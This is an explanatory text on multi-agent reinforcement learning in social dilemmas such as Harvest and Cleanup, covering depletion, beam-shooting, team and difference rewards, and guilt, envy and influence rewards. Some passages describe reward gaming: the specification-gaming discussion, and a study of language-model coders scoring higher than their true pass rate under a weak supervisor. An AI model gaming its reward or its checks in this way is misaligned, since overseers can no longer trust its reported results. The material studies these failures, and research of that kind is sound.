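The episode numbers are approximate and may differ in another run. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how many runs the training curves were averaged over, but the published figure still does not include this number. Perolat and colleagues also give the episode length as 1,000 steps in some places and 1,100 in another.

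### Why each agent keeps eating

A short calculation shows why the trees can go bare even if every agent learns well. Suppose eating an apple earns 1 but destroys L apples that would have grown later, and N agents share that loss equally. The changes in the eater's return and in the group's total are

$$\text{eater: } 1-\frac{L}{N},\qquad \text{group: } 1-L.$$

Eating therefore pays the individual and harms the group whenever L lies between 1 and N.

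If twelve agents share the loss of five future apples equally, the one that eats gains 1 and loses about 0.42, for a net gain of 0.58. Each of the other eleven loses 0.42, and the group as a whole loses 4. If all twelve eat such an apple, each gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. An agent that held back alone would do worse still, losing 4.58 to the other eleven and gaining nothing. Perolat and colleagues make the same argument in words, saying that even a clever agent that saw the trap could not prevent the outcome by restraining itself.

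Whether an agent should eat or wait depends on how many agents share the trees. A lone agent bears the full loss, so it has a net loss of 4 from eating the same apple and should wait. With four agents, each bears 1.25 of the loss, and waiting is still slightly better. With more than five, eating is better. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) explains depletion in a later version of Harvest in the same way. In its experiments, the best result came with one agent, although several should in principle have been able to match it.

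In the game, L varies from apple to apple. Under the 2017 growth rules, an empty spot refills as quickly with five apples nearby as with six, so picking from a thick patch does little damage. Taking a patch's last apple could prevent more than twelve future ones from growing, in which case, under the formula, even a selfish agent would do better to leave it. But the formula leaves out the risk that a rival takes the spared apple, so the incentive to eat is stronger than the formula implies.

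Discounting adds to that pressure. If the five lost apples would have arrived 100 steps later on average, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values them at about 1.8 apples now, and one of twelve agents counts its share of the loss as 0.15 apples. A lone agent would still wait at that delay, but at an average delay of 200 steps the five apples would be worth about 0.7, and it would eat immediately. Impatience alone could therefore cause some over-picking, but the lone agent's success shows that impatience was not a serious obstacle on the small map.

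### How shooting brought the apples back

The beam removes its target for 25 steps, so frequent shooting leaves fewer agents picking apples at any moment. Keeping an average of four of the twelve agents out of play during a 1,000-step episode would take 160 removals, or about one every six steps. The remaining eight could pick freely with less risk of stripping the trees.

Excluding competitors can sustain the apple supply without any agent learning restraint. With eight agents sharing the loss, an agent that eats an apple and thereby prevents five future ones still has a net gain of 0.38. Removed agents also return after 25 steps, so a shooter on an open map cannot count on being the one to eat the apples it leaves. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among learning agents, likewise attributes sustainability in Harvest to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

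Perolat and colleagues tested the role of shooting by disabling the beam and retraining the agents. Sustainability was considerably lower, and agents often ran out of apples before the episode finished. Shooting helped, but this comparison does not show how. The trees might have recovered because fewer agents were picking, or because agents learned to avoid areas where others were likely to shoot them. Removing agents at random, at the same rate as shooting did, would help separate these explanations, but Perolat and colleagues report no such run.

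Later work supports the finding that being unable to fight does not by itself make self-interested agents hold back. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the collection of test games, includes agents that learned never to fire in Harvest. They still picked apples unsustainably, as did other self-interested agents trained with the same algorithm. The resident agents can protect the trees by shooting these visitors whenever they come too close to a patch.

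Recovery through shooting also depends on how the agents learn. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reran the game in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, and agents trained with PPO, a widely used newer algorithm, never left the depletion phase.

The rules of the beam also matter. In the laboratory experiments that inspired the game, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a temporary removal, which they considered more realistic because it affected the game itself and not only the scores. The reviewer who had asked about the number of runs was unconvinced and wanted a comparison with penalties. With fines, as in the 2018 version of Harvest, agents keep picking after they are hit. Fines might deter overharvesting, but they cannot protect the trees by taking agents out of play.

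### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues allowed only one of the twelve agents to use the beam. That agent learned to control a territory, driving the others out and harvesting sustainably inside. Across repeated runs, the armed agents covered less of the map than the unarmed ones but collected more apples. The eleven unarmed agents stripped the area left to them, which was most of the map.

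All twelve agents received the same reward for eating an apple, but the armed agent had a reason to leave some on the trees because it could expect to eat what grew back. In the calculation above, its territory had an N close to 1. The careful harvester and the careless ones learned side by side on the same map, so this result is stronger evidence than the lone-agent run that the conflict over access caused the depletion. Perolat and colleagues note that people have also divided shared resources into territories, in real fisheries and in laboratory games.

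They next gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls. Three maps had the same arrangement of apples. On the first, each region had a single entrance. On the second, each had two more entrances, and the third had no inner walls. A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in one corner grew closer together and so came back faster.

Returns were more unequal on the maps where an agent could block a single entrance. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues identified the most successful agent in the first 1,000 episodes of each run and followed its later returns. When all the regions were equally rich, its advantage eventually faded. On the map with a richer corner, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage.

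An agent that keeps all the others out of a patch has a reason to conserve the trees there. Exclusion can therefore protect the trees, but most designers would not want one agent to keep the patch for itself.

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they stopped shooting. They mixed policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, from no shooters to twelve, and compared the average returns. By episode 3,000, shooters earned more than non-shooters in every mixture. An agent always did better as a shooter, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to shoot. But the group's average return was highest with five shooters and seven non-shooters. The NIPS reviewer thought the plot showed a peak at six non-shooters, but on either reading the group did best when far fewer than twelve agents shot.

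Shooting is thus a social dilemma of its own. Some shooting helped the group by limiting the harvest, but each agent had an incentive to shoot even when the group already had too many shooters. The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, when apples were still plentiful, replacing a shooter with a non-shooter lowered the returns of both kinds of agent. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were already non-shooters, replacing another shooter helped the remaining shooters and hurt the other non-shooters. This may be because the remaining shooters had one fewer rival shooting at them, while the non-shooters had one more competitor for the apples they could reach.

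### What efficiency and sustainability leave out

Efficiency and sustainability both fell during the collapse and then climbed slightly above their starting levels. Judged only by those two measures, the last phase looks like a success, and a reader might conclude that the agents had discovered that over-picking does harm and had learned to share.

The measures can completely fail to distinguish two groups that behave differently. In a hypothetical example, each group has twelve agents and picks 600 apples at a steady pace over 1,000 steps. In the first group, every agent stays in play and picks slowly. In the second, the agents shoot one another often enough to keep four of them out at any time, and the other eight pick 50% faster than agents in the first group. The removals are spread evenly across all twelve.

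| Measure | Restrained group | Shooting group |
|---|---|---|
| Apples picked | 600 | 600 |
| Efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sustainability | about 500 | about 500 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 |
| Peace | 12 | 8 |
| Removals | 0 | 160 |

Only the peace metric differs between the two groups. Equality is the same in both because every agent spends the same amount of time out of the game. Equality falls when one agent does most of the shooting, as it did on the maps with single entrances.

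Peace can also mislead, because it measures only the time agents spend out of the game. If an armed agent has guarded its territory for so long that the other eleven have learned to stay away, it hardly needs to fire. Peace is then close to its maximum, even though the threat of removal still keeps the others away from the best trees. The rate of fire that Leibo and colleagues measured in Gathering would include missed shots, which peace ignores, but it would also be low in this case. To detect the exclusion, a researcher would have to look at where each agent goes, as Perolat and colleagues did when they measured how widely the agents moved.

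### Whether this is specification gaming

The agents' behavior in Harvest is arguably not an exploit, because they earned points only as intended, by eating apples. It also left all of them with lower scores. At the low point, they earned less than half the reward they had earned by moving at random. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, outscored human players while failing to race.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) put such cases in a different category, "conflict", which covers failures to cooperate among agents with different goals, including social dilemmas. They argue that aligning each agent with the person or organisation it serves will not prevent conflict if those parties have diverging interests. For example, twelve pickers that each perfectly obeyed a different owner could still strip a shared orchard.

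The other answer starts from the designer's aim. If the designer wanted a lasting harvest, the agents did what they were rewarded for and the designer still didn't get it. In the broad sense that Krakovna and colleagues use, the "task specification" includes putting twelve agents in one orchard and giving them a beam, as well as rewarding each for its own apples. On this view, the specification is still at fault even though the group's total reward fell, because no agent's training depended on that total. Each agent learned to improve its own score given what the others were doing, which is what the designer had chosen to reward.

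The recovery is harder to classify. A designer who asked only for a large and lasting harvest would have got one, by a method that the instructions neither mentioned nor ruled out. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and acknowledge that there is no objective way to separate them. A fishery manager might welcome guarded territories if they saved the fish, but someone responsible for the excluded fishers probably would not.

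The 2017 experiments set out to observe self-interested learners, so their results are better described as conflict between agents than as a specification error. But an engineer who used the same reward to run a real harvest would have made a specification error. Counting each agent's apples more accurately wouldn't fix it. The engineer would have to change which agents can reach the trees or whose apples count toward each agent's reward.

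## Agents paid for the group's total

The simplest fix for an over-picked orchard is to count everyone's apples toward every agent's reward. This is a team reward, a single number, computed from the group's result, that every agent receives. In the earlier Harvest example, eating an apple rewarded the eater but left its group of twelve with 4 fewer apples. With a team reward, the eater's own reward also falls by 4, so it should wait. It also has no reason to eat the apple before a rival does, because it gets the same reward whoever eats it.

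A team reward also improves the five-agent orchard. When two agents clean, the total is 120 apples, and it falls to 80 if any one agent changes jobs. An agent paid the total would lose 40 by switching, so two cleaners are stable. No other number of cleaners is stable, because some agent could raise the total by changing jobs.

Any of ten different pairs of agents could do the cleaning, and the reward is the same whichever pair does it. If all five agents independently clean with the same probability, they average about 84 apples at best. To reach 120, they have to settle into different roles.

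### Spurious rewards

A team reward removes the conflict between the agents' interests, but they still have to learn what to do. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents that shared a single reward and identified two ways learning fails.

One problem is spurious reward, which arises because an agent sees only its own surroundings but is rewarded for what its teammates do out of sight. If it is turning on the spot when a teammate eats an apple behind a wall, it may learn to value that movement. Such coincidences would average out if the teammates always behaved the same way, but they are learning and experimenting too. Sunehag and colleagues cite 1998 work in which independent learners could not distinguish a teammate's experiments from randomness in the game, and failed at a game with only three actions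 per player.

In the orchard, the group's total can be a weak signal of how an agent's own choice affects the harvest. Suppose all five agents choose their jobs by tossing a coin. The group averages 75 apples when a particular agent cleans and 87.5 when it picks, a difference of 12.5, because random choice produces slightly too many cleaners. The other four agents' choices give the total a standard deviation of about 33. The agent would need to try each job about 57 times before the difference was twice its standard error, and by then its teammates would probably have changed their behaviour.

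### The lazy agent

One network could control all the agents and see everything they see, which would remove the problem of unseen actions, but it would have to choose among every combination of their actions. With eight actions each, two agents have 64 combinations and five have 32,768. Sunehag and colleagues found that this centralised approach consistently failed on fairly simple tasks. In one experiment, it learned to use one agent and leave the other idle.

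When agents are rewarded for the group's total, one can become a "lazy agent" that sits idle. It stops exploring because its attempts get in the way of a teammate that has already learned something useful. For example, in a football team rewarded for goals, the weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

The same can happen when two agents carry items through a narrow corridor. Suppose the skilled agent earns 8 points per trip. A beginner that enters the corridor blocks one such trip and completes its own only one time in ten. Each attempt earns the team 0.8 points on average but loses it the 8 points from the blocked trip. The beginner does better by staying out, even if two skilled agents could eventually earn nearly twice as much as one.

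A lazy agent looks like a free-rider, but helping the team would raise its own reward if it had learned how to help. It therefore needs a way to practise, or a clearer signal of what its own actions achieve, whereas a free-rider needs a different incentive.

### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues tried to provide that signal without designing a separate reward for each agent. They estimated the team's future reward as a sum of values, one per agent:

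$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d,a^1,\dots,a^d)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i).$$

Here $h^i$ is what agent *i* has observed so far, $a^i$ is its action and d is the number of agents. Training adjusts all the parts to reduce the difference between their sum and the team's reward plus the network's estimate of later reward. If one agent can see the apple it is about to eat, its part can predict the reward, which leaves less for the network to attribute to a teammate that was only turning on the spot.

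After training, the agents can act separately. Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's observations and action, so the sum is largest when every agent picks the action that maximizes its own term.

The researchers tested this method on three kinds of task:

| Task | What the two agents do | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Cross to opposite ends of a map | 1 each time an agent reaches its goal |
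| Fetch | Carry items from the far side back to a drop point | 3 for a pick-up, 5 for a drop-off |
| Checkers | Reach apples behind a wall of lemons | First agent: 10 per apple, −10 per lemon; second agent: 1 and −1 |

There were seven tasks: Checkers, plus Switch and Fetch each on an open map, a map with one corridor and a map with two. Each agent saw only a five-by-five window of squares, and its beam had no effect on the other agent. In Checkers, the best plan is for the second agent to eat the lemons that block the way and leave the apples to the first.

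Nine agent designs were each trained ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes a run. Some learned independently from the team reward, some were centralised, and others used value decomposition, with or without extras such as shared network weights. The designs with value decomposition did much better than the independent learners and the fully centralised design. Scores are relative to the best design on each task, so they are better evidence about which designs did well than about how close they came to perfect play.

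When the researchers plotted the separate values in Fetch, an agent's value rose just before that agent dropped off an item, although the training reward never identified which agent had scored.

Value decomposition did not always prevent laziness, which persisted on the one-corridor version of Fetch when agents had separate networks. Sharing network weights helped because anything one agent learned was then available to the other. Adding a label for each agent's role solved that task perfectly and also helped in Switch, where the agents need to behave differently. But shared weights caused trouble in Checkers because one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

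A sum also cannot represent how the value of one agent's job depends on the jobs others choose at the same time. When the orchard agents choose at random, the best-fitting sum assigns picking a value 12.5 higher than cleaning for each agent. If all five acted on these values at once, nobody would clean. A sum works much better once two agents have settled into cleaning, because any one agent switching jobs then lowers the group's total by 40. Sunehag and colleagues left more complicated ways of combining the values to future work.

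### Difference rewards

An older method calculates each agent's contribution instead of learning it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) warned that team rewards are often poor choices because agents have trouble learning from them. It proposed rewarding an agent with the group's result minus the result without that agent, now usually called a difference reward:

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i}).$$

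G is the group's result, z is what all the agents did, and $z_{-i}$ is z without agent *i*. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use the reward's original name, "wonderful life utility", which comes from the Frank Capra film because the reward compares the group's result with what it would be if the agent had never existed.

The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does. Any change in its behaviour therefore changes $D_i$ by exactly as much as it changes G, and an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the group's result. In the orchard, with the absent agent treated as idle, the rewards are:

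| Cleaners | Group total | A cleaner's difference reward | A picker's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

With two cleaners, the group gathers 120 apples and every agent is worth 40. Without one of the cleaners, only 80 apples would grow, and without one of the pickers, the other two could gather only 80. With three cleaners, each cleaner is worth nothing, because the other two would still let more apples grow than the pickers could gather. If one of the three switches to picking, its reward rises from 0 to 40, and the total rises by the same amount, from 80 to 120.

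The difference reward is also less noisy. If the agents choose jobs at random, the average gap between picking and cleaning is 12.5 under both rewards, but subtracting the total the group would have earned without the agent removes much of the variation caused by the others. With the difference reward, the agent needs to try each job about 24 times to detect the gap as reliably as it would in 57 tries of each with the team reward.

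Tumer and Wolpert (2004), in *A Survey of Collectives*, compare a team reward to stock options. Options align an employee's interests with the company's, but they motivate people better in small companies, where each person can see how their work affects the share price. Tumer and Wolpert also suggest comparing an agent with an average version of itself rather than with its absence, which usually makes learning easier. In the orchard this barely helps, cutting the number of tries from about 24 to 22.

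In their experiments, Wolpert and Tumer found that difference rewards performed orders of magnitude better than team rewards on some versions of a game in which agents decide each night whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. They also used these rewards to route packets through data networks. Routing costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each packet took its own lowest-cost route than with their method, even though they could only roughly estimate what each routing decision affected. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) later combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping.

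### What would have happened otherwise

To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what the group would have achieved without the agent. The designer can calculate this from the orchard's formula, but few real tasks have one. Sunehag and colleagues considered difference rewards impractical for many problems because calculating them requires knowing the whole system's state.

Wolpert and Tumer take a complete record of what happened, set everything the agent's action affected to zero, and recalculate the group's score. They need the record and the scoring formula, but they don't need to run the system again or model how events would otherwise have unfolded.

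This shortcut doesn't work well in Cleanup. If the designer deletes only an agent's own actions and the apples it ate, the other agents' apples stay in the record, including those that grew because this agent cleaned the river. A full-time cleaner then gets a difference reward of zero, and a picker's difference reward equals the number of apples it ate, which is the same as giving individual rewards. If the designer instead deletes everything the cleaning affected, nearly all later apples disappear from the comparison, and the agent effectively gets the team reward.

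To value an agent's cleaning properly, the designer would have to replay the episode without that agent and let the others respond to the dirtier river. This requires about one extra run per agent for every episode in a simulator, and is often impossible outside one.

### Larger teams and partial sharing

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, trained teams of different sizes in Cleanup. Reward was highest in teams of two or four, where half the agents cleaned the river and half picked apples. In the team of four, the two cleaners divided the river between them. Larger teams tended to earn less. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch and added few apples.

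Radke and colleagues argue that teammates help at first because an agent that cleans can receive a reward when another eats. If each teammate eats on 10% of steps, an agent gets a reward on 10% of steps with one teammate and 41% with five. But the agent would receive those same rewards if it stood still, so it learns to clean from them only to the extent that cleaning makes them more frequent. As the team grows, each agent's effect becomes harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

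The team reward in this study is an average, so it can fall while the group's total rises. For example, if four agents average 100 apples each, they pick 400 in total, but six agents averaging 70 pick 420. The duplicated cleaning and the tendency of agents in larger teams to act more randomly are better evidence of a learning problem than the lower average.

An earlier study, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), avoids this difficulty by holding the population fixed. It gave each of six agents in Cleanup a weighted mix of the agent's own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. With some mixes, the agents earned over 30% more than when they were all rewarded only for the population's average, and equality stayed high.

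The orchard shows why agents don't have to share everything. Guo and colleagues include a scheme called reward exchange in their test suite. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$U_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

With two cleaners in the orchard, a cleaner gets 30(1 − s) from the pickers. If it switches to picking, it gets 20s from its own apples and 15(1 − s) from the others. Cleaning gives the higher reward as long as s is below 3/7, so each agent can keep up to about 43% of its own reward without giving a cleaner a reason to leave the best arrangement. Keeping that share gives an agent a stronger signal about its own picking than a full team reward would. A cleaner's reward still comes entirely from other agents' apples, so keeping a share doesn't solve its credit assignment problem.

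### Dividing rewards among language models

These problems also appear in teams of language models trained by reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent challenge, though it uses the term for any agent that contributes little and relies on others, which could include free-riders. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that uniform credit gives a decisive message the same weight as routine chatter. Judging the agent that assigns work to the others is even harder, because its choice has to be compared with a division of labour that never took place.

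*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for the team's accuracy with credit for each agent's contribution and a reward for how well it uses tools. Its method is based on the Shapley value, which divides a group's result by crediting each agent with the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the orchard with two cleaners, the Shapley value is 26 apples for each cleaner and about 22.7 for each picker, which add up to 120. The difference rewards add up to 200, because removing any one agent would reduce the total by 40.

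The design of the team reward also affects how hard it is to assign credit. *COSAC* (2026) trained groups of models to answer multiple-choice questions using two team rewards and a blend of them. The first reward was the share of agents that answered correctly. The second was the same share if the most common answer was correct and zero otherwise, so a lone correct answer earned nothing. The study's counterfactual method did best under all three, with the largest lead under the second reward. The test used only ten questions, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

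In all of this work, the team reward is meant to measure real success. Dividing the reward more accurately among the agents can't by itself fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the group's score includes the earlier cleaning bonus of 50, so that it is highest when all five agents clean and nobody picks. Each cleaner's difference reward is 50, while an agent that switched to picking would get 40. The difference reward therefore keeps all five cleaning, and its clearer signal might help them learn this bad arrangement faster.

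In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, an unreviewed Stanford course report, Park trained teams of three language models to write code, using scores from a weaker model that often approved code that failed its tests. With a shared reward, the weaker model's average score exceeded the true pass rate by 0.25. With counterfactual credit, which depends on how much each agent changed the score, the gap was 0.03 and more of the code worked. However, Park multiplied each agent's training signal by its credit, so agents that barely changed the score would also have learned little. The gap may have been smaller because the agents were trained less strongly on the flawed score. The experiment also used only one pair of models on one kind of task.

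## Rewards with a social motive added

A designer can also keep each agent's own score and add a term that depends on how the others are doing. Hughes and colleagues tried this in the 2018 study that introduced Cleanup. Their agents still earned a reward of 1 for each apple, but lost some reward whenever they were earning more or less than the others. Such a term is an intrinsic reward, because the agent computes it internally instead of receiving it from the game.

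Hughes and colleagues decided against a team reward because it leads to lazy agents and spurious rewards, needs a collective score that may be private, and may make agents adapt too closely to one set of teammates. They also wanted to find out how altruism emerges in individuals, and a team reward would have built it in from the start.

### Payoff curves for many players

A payoff table works well for two players, but five agents with two options each have 32 combinations. Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which reduces the game to two curves. Take one agent and suppose that ℓ of the other N − 1 cooperate. Let C(ℓ) be its average return if it cooperates too, and D(ℓ) its average return if it defects. The game is a social dilemma if

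$$C(N-1)>D(0),\qquad C(N-1)>C(0),$$

and if D(ℓ) is greater than C(ℓ) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. These are the two-player conditions extended to a group: cooperation by all must beat both defection by all and cooperating alone. This notation counts only the other agents, because the 2018 definition switches between that count and the total number of cooperators.

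The curves also show where a group is likely to settle. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection curve is higher, because an agent gains by defecting, and to rise where the cooperation curve is higher.

By this definition, the five-agent orchard isn't a social dilemma if cooperating means cleaning for a whole episode, because five cleaners harvest no more than five pickers. It is one if cooperating means taking turns, with each agent cleaning in two episodes out of five. Five cooperators then average 24 apples each per episode. An agent that skips its turns averages 32, getting 40 in each of the three episodes when two others clean and 20 in each of the two when its partner cleans alone. Greed therefore favours defecting, but fear doesn't, because a lone cooperator and an agent in a group of defectors both get nothing.

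The result of the test thus depends on which policies the researcher counts as cooperation. Hughes and colleagues restricted what some of their agents could do. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which has its own versions of Cleanup and Harvest, instead instructed a language model, GPT-6-Luna. The prompt told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. Defectors could still clean, and no agent knew the others' roles. Both games met the conditions.

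### Guilt and envy as penalties

The penalty for inequality comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which helps explain why people in laboratory games often give up money for the sake of a fairer split. If player *i* receives $r_i$, its utility is

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt. In their study, an "envious" agent has a positive α and a "guilty" agent has a positive β.

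The formula assumes that each player gets a single payoff. In Harvest, two equally successful agents seldom eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would put each of them ahead in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a trace, a running total of its rewards that gradually fades:

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t.$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The traces replace the single payoffs in both penalties:

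$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0).$$

Every agent could see every other agent's trace. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### Guilt as a proxy

The guilt penalty measures how far an agent is ahead of the others, which is a proxy for what the designer wants: agents that clean the river or spare the trees. An agent can shrink the penalty as the designer intends, by cleaning so that the others eat more. But it can also shrink the penalty by picking fewer apples, even if the apples it leaves go to waste, and the penalty disappears if the whole group is equally poor.

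The orchard shows how these responses compete. Suppose all five agents have a guilt weight of β and no envy, and apply the one-shot formula to their apples for the episode. With two cleaners, each cleaner has no apples, is ahead of nobody and scores 0. If one of them switches to picking, it gets 20 apples and is 20 ahead of the remaining cleaner, so it scores

$$20-\frac{\beta}{4}\times 20=20-5\beta.$$

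The agent therefore keeps cleaning only if β is greater than 4. That is a very large weight, since in a two-player game an agent with β above 1 would throw away its own apples to reduce its lead.

The same weight also changes what the pickers do:

| Cleaners | Apples per picker | Picker's score after guilt | Cleaning is better for a picker when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 − 5β | 4 |
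| 2 | 40 | 40 − 20β | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 − 30β | 1.33 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 − 40β | 1 |

With two cleaners, the pickers start to prefer cleaning once the guilt weight β passes 2, well below the weight needed to keep the second cleaner cleaning. Two cleaners are therefore never stable when all five agents have the same β. When β is above 4, every picker switches to cleaning. Nothing is harvested, and the guilt penalty is zero because no agent is ahead of another.

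A mixed group does better. If two agents have a guilt weight above 4 and the other three have no guilt, the two guilty agents clean while the others pick. The group gathers 120 apples, but the guilty agents get none.

### How smoothing changes the weight

A threshold of 4 seems to rule out the weight of 0.05 that worked in Cleanup, but the two numbers aren't on the same scale. In the one-shot formula, an agent pays once for each apple of advantage. With traces, it pays at every step until the apple fades from its total. If an agent stays ahead of all the others, one apple costs it β at the step when it eats, βγλ at the next step, and so on. Later penalties also count for less because of discounting, so the full cost is

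$$\beta\left[1+\gamma^2\lambda+(\gamma^2\lambda)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma^2\lambda}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a stated weight of 0.05 has the effect of about 0.4 if λ is 0.9, 1.1 if λ is 0.975 and 2.5 if λ is 1. Someone who copies the weight but changes λ therefore trains agents on a noticeably different reward.

This conversion is rough because the penalty stops if the other agents catch up. That also makes cleaning attractive, since it lets the other agents' traces rise, whereas an agent that only stops eating has to wait for its own trace to fade.

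### Guilt in Cleanup

In groups of five guilty agents in Cleanup, two learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group earned a high return rather than ending up equally poor. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a total of 275 for inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 for agents trained with the same algorithm, A3C, on their own apples alone.

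Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt penalty until some time after the behaviour that caused it, and the benefit disappeared. A delayed penalty still takes reward from agents that get ahead, so changed incentives can't fully explain the original success. The result suggests that the guilt penalty also helped with credit assignment. An agent that eats while others clean is normally worse off only much later, when the river fills up, but the undelayed penalty arrives as soon as the agent pulls ahead.

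In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues work out when guilt can sustain cooperation. Suppose that in the short term each defector earns d and each cooperator earns a smaller amount c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group's average by s(d − c). With a guilt weight of w, its score is

$$d-w\,s\,(d-c),$$

which is less than c once s is greater than 1/w. A weight of 2 therefore works only when more than half the group already cooperates, and a weight below 1 never works. The orchard follows the same rule. With two cleaners, half of a picker's four companions clean, and the picker would rather join them once β exceeds 2.

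Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation but not start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalty helps in Cleanup because early learning there produces several cooperators. In Harvest, agents first learn to defect, and guilt brought only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues add that the guilt signal in Harvest is noisy because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

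The need for many cooperators is also a weakness. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that guilt produced cooperation only when every agent had it. An agent with no guilt can pick while the others clean, and the guilt penalty gives the cleaners no reason to resist.

### Envy in Harvest

Envy had the opposite results. It greatly improved outcomes in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it, but did not improve them in Cleanup.

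The envious agent protected the trees by fining others. Suppose an agent with an envy weight of 5 is 10 points behind one rival and level with the other three, so it loses 12.5 points at every step. If it hits the rival, the rival loses 50 points and falls far behind. The shooter loses 1 point for firing, which puts it 1 point behind the other three, and its penalty falls to 3.75 points per step. The smaller penalty makes up for the lost point within one step.

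An envious agent gains reward by fining whoever is ahead, regardless of the state of the trees. In Harvest, the agents ahead tend to be the ones picking too fast, so the fines discourage overharvesting as it happens. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty, agents no longer learned to police effectively.

Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation that envy produced as "grossly inefficient". Fines cancelled so much of what the agents earned that their collective return was much lower than the number of apples they ate would suggest. The researchers compare this to laboratory games in which people also waste resources on punishment.

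In Cleanup, the cleaners fall behind. With two cleaners, an envy weight of α lowers each cleaner's reward by 30α, because the three pickers are each 40 apples ahead. A lone cleaner loses 20α and can remove this penalty by quitting, so any amount of envy gives it a reason to quit, even though all five agents then get nothing. Fining the pickers might reduce the gap, but as Hughes and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

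A small side experiment shows more clearly that envious agents will make others worse off to reach equality. In the Take apples game, two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many. The agent on the right can press a button that destroys all the apples the other agent hasn't yet collected. Ordinary agents had no reason to press it, since it brings them no apples, but envious agents did press it. In a companion game, guilty agents gave away their own uneaten apples. Both behaviours match what the formula rewards, though only the second looks like cooperation.

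Hughes and colleagues' theory of why envy works in Harvest also depends on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors. They suggest that the easiest way to avoid a policing agent may be to stop overharvesting, and that agents that fine others may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither follows from the reward.

### Paying agents for influence

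The inequity-averse agents needed to see one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues wanted to avoid that, so they paid agents for changing what others do. For each agent *k*, the reward adds up its influence on every other agent *j*:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\Big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the predicted probability of each action by *j*, given what *k* did. The second is the same prediction averaged over the actions *k* might have taken instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ, and is zero if *k*'s choice did not affect the prediction. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the apples it collects.

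The influence reward doesn't depend on whether the influence helps. Suppose a neighbour cleans with a probability of 50% on average. An action that raises the probability to 90% earns about 0.37, and one that lowers it to 10% earns the same. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards.

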